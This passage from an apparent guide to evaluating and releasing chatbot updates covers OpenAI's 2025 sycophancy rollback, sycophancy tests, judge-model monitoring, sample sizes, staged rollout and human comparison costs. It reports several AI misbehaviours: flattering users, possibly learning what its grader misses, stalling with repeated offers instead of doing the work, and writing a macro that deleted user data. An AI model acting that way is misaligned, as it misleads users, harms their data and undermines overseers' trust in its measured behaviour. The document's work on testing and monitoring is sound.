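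The offline tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its changed tone and style. Nobody had asked the testers to look for flattery, and no release test measured it, even though OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and its published guidelines for the model discouraged flattery. Research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users.

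OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the favourable numbers and released the update. The A/B evidence was weaker than it looked, because the test counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the update had added to the reward. The test also measured side-by-side preferences and usage, which can favour flattery too.

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began the release |
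| Friday 25 April | Completed it |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable, and changed the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | Published the second account |

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a release, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations. In the first account, OpenAI had said it would change how it collected and used feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

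### What critics said and what OpenAI has done since

The developer Simon Willison called the first account relatively thin but welcomed the second. Willison (2025) compared it to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was in a personality. He told Fortune (2025) that people might make important life decisions based on advice meant only to make them feel good.

Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, was more critical. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025), Adler wrote that OpenAI should have had tests for sycophancy, and asked what they would have shown and whether the rollback had solved the problem. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* argues that OpenAI released the update too early, despite its public promises of "rigorous measurement".

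A basic test for flattery is not hard to build. The Fortune article mentions two measurable symptoms: a model drops a correct answer when the user challenges it, or it gives different answers to differently worded versions of a question. The furniture company could write 200 pairs of messages about sofas bought 60 days ago. In one message of each pair, the customer insists that a return is still possible, and in the other, the customer assumes that it is too late. The model should make the same decision in both cases because the facts are the same.

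OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored responses for sycophancy and used the scores as a training reward. On a fixed set of conversations, the sycophancy score fell 64%, from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The two measurements agree, which is encouraging, but if the grader that supplied the reward also made the measurements, some of the improvement may come from the model learning what that grader misses.

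In October 2025 OpenAI added test sets for emotional reliance and mental health, and reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI just updated how ChatGPT’s most-used model works again, details here* shows that the company announced even modest changes in style in 2026. GPT-6 Astra had to pass alignment tests and a period of restricted use before OpenAI's staff could widely use it as a coding agent. OpenAI introduced these measures because of the model's hacking ability and an earlier security incident, not as a direct response to the flattery problem.

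OpenAI also uses language models to search conversations after release. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes judge models that look for conversations in which the user's mood worsens, then identify what the model did wrong. These conversations were about twice as likely to break OpenAI's guidelines. In one, the model ended eight turns in a row with the same offer instead of doing the work. In another, it wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted all of the user's data. The method is less suited to detecting flattery, since flattered users may leave in a better mood.

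There are also reasons for doubt. Williams and colleagues did not track flattery in general, though two of their 20 faults, encouraging dependence and reinforcing delusions, are related to it. The system card for the August 2026 update to ChatGPT, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), lists no section on sycophancy in its contents, though OpenAI may still test for it.

Tests of the August update also conflicted. In simulated conversations with difficult users, the share of responses that broke the self-harm policy rose from 3.3% with the previous model to 9.9%. OpenAI saw no such increase in online experiments, released the update, and said it would keep monitoring and investigate the discrepancy. OpenAI had built the simulation around hard cases, so it overstates the risk in ordinary use. Still, OpenAI again gave more weight to reassuring results from users than to a warning from another check, though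 this time it published the warning on the day of release.

### How many responses the checks need

If a fault affects a share *p* of responses, the number a team must inspect to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

For a fault in one response out of 1,000, that is about 3,000 responses. The furniture company's 250 questions would have only a 22% chance of revealing such a fault, even if they were typical of its traffic. The assistant writes 80,000 responses a week, about 80 of which would contain the fault.

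A reader or judge model can see a fault without recognising it. If it notices only half of the cases of a 1-in-1,000 fault, the company needs 6,000 replies for a 95% chance of noticing one. A new kind of fault is harder to recognise, because one strange reply looks like an accident. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably detect a new fault only after ten cases. The company needs about 15,700 replies for a 95% chance of seeing ten cases of a 1-in-1,000 fault.

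An A/B test has to measure a difference between two rates, which takes far more data. For a relative change *d* in a signal with rate *p*, the number of observations per version is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16\,(1-p)}{p\,d^2}$$

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. If the furniture company splits its traffic equally and wants to detect a 10% relative change, it needs:

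| Signal | Current rate | Needed per version | Time to collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart on a reply | 0.1% | 1.6 million replies | 40 weeks |
| Thumbs-up in a conversation | 1.5% | 105,000 conversations | 10.5 weeks |
| Customer writes again within a week | 18% | 7,300 conversations | 5 days, plus a week's wait |

Detecting a 5% change takes four times as many. The company should therefore base its A/B tests on repeat contacts.

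The formula assumes independent observations, but one user may give hearts to everything. If each user sends *m* prompts and the correlation between one user's reactions is ρ, the required number is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With ten prompts per user and a correlation of 0.05, the 1.6 million becomes 2.3 million. Meta's test, with at least a million prompts per variant, was therefore small for the 9.7% gain it reported for its moderate variant.

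Rare harms need very large tests too. Williams and colleagues found that 3.7 of every 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4 were unsafe responses about self-harm. Detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 640,000 graded responses per version. OpenAI's reassuring online result in August 2026 is convincing only if the test was about that large. Most other companies couldn't run such a test, so they have to rely on difficult offline prompts for their worst risks.

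### Staged release and rollback

After the A/B test, the team might raise the candidate's share of traffic from 10% to 30% and then to 100%, with several days at each stage. At 10% of traffic, the assistant writes 8,000 replies a week, so a judge model can inspect 3,000 replies in under three days. Each stage should last long enough for the slowest important measure to show a result. A customer who was falsely promised a refund may take a week to complain, which is longer than the two days OpenAI took to go from first release to full release.

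The team should decide in advance what will stop the release and who can order the stop outside office hours. Changing the system prompt can reduce the harm while the team restores the older model, as it did at OpenAI. The older model needs its own prompt, tools and settings, and the team should practise switching back before it has to.

The previous version must also pass the current tests. A version from before the return rule changed would tell a customer with a 35-day-old sofa that it is too late to return it. If the company has to use that version, the prompt must state the new rule.

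Restoring an earlier version of the model doesn't undo what the assistant has already told people. The company has to search the faulty version's conversations for promises and decide which to honour. It should also keep that version's replies and their ratings out of the next training set until someone has checked them. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data, and believes that reusing a model's own outputs for training can reinforce a verbal habit like this.

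### The labour of human comparison

A thorough blind comparison might use 1,000 pairs of replies, with three people each spending five minutes on every pair. That takes 250 hours per release, or 3,000 hours a year for monthly releases, which is more than one full-time job.

Five minutes is enough to evaluate a short support reply but not a long conversation. After GPT-5 launched, Surge AI, which sells human evaluation, ran a double-blind test to find out whether the model was worse than GPT-4o. Its 490 evaluators spent 750 hours on 850 conversations, or about 53 minutes per conversation.

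A small team can save time by collecting one label per pair. Labeling 3,000 pairs once takes 250 hours, the same as labeling 1,000 pairs three times, but gives a more precise overall win rate because it covers more messages. Labeling 400 pairs once takes 33 hours and gives a margin of error of about ±5 points. Repeated labels are still useful for a few hundred pairs, since a reply that all three readers dislike probably contains a real fault.

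People cannot compare every version when releases come as fast as in Cursor's live training. One release every five hours adds up to 1,752 a year. At 250 hours of labelling per release, that would take 438,000 hours, the work of about 240 full-time employees. Teams that release this often must rely on automatic checks.

Automatic checks are good at catching known faults, such as broken commands or wrong refund amounts, but poor at catching a new behavior that nobody has described or harm that takes a week to appear.

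Small losses can also add up unnoticed. If each release lowers accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, no single comparison with the previous version will detect it, but after a week of five-hour cycles the total loss is more than 3 points. A team that releases this often should therefore also compare its current version with a fixed one from several weeks earlier. Weekly human comparisons would take 13,000 hours a year, and monthly ones 3,000. Between these comparisons, the team could require a person's approval whenever a monitored measure has moved too far from its value for the fixed version.

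### When a prompt or supervised tuning is cheaper

Many problems don't need reinforcement learning. If the company extends its return period, it can put the new rule in the system prompt the same day and remove it just as easily. OpenAI notes that system prompts are easy to change but affect a model's behaviour less than further training does. System prompts suit facts and clear rules better than ingrained behaviour such as flattery.

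A prompt can also confine a change to one topic. If the software adds the assembly instructions only to conversations about assembly, the model receives the same input as before in every other conversation, so the team has to retest only that topic and the rule that selects it.

Supervised tuning makes sense when staff can write the right answer and prompting alone has not worked well enough. Writing 400 example replies at ten minutes each takes about 67 hours, and no reward model is needed. This approach requires less labeling, but it still changes the model's weights, so the model needs the same release checks.

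Reinforcement learning is worth the effort when neither a rule nor example replies are enough, and when the improvement affects enough conversations. The company's first release cut repeat contacts from 18.0% to 15.5%, or 500 fewer a week. If each takes ten minutes of staff time, the release saves 83 hours a week and makes up for a 250-hour evaluation in three weeks. If assembly makes up 3% of conversations, the same improvement on that topic alone would save 2.5 hours a week and take almost two years to make up for the evaluation. The company should therefore try a prompt for assembly first.
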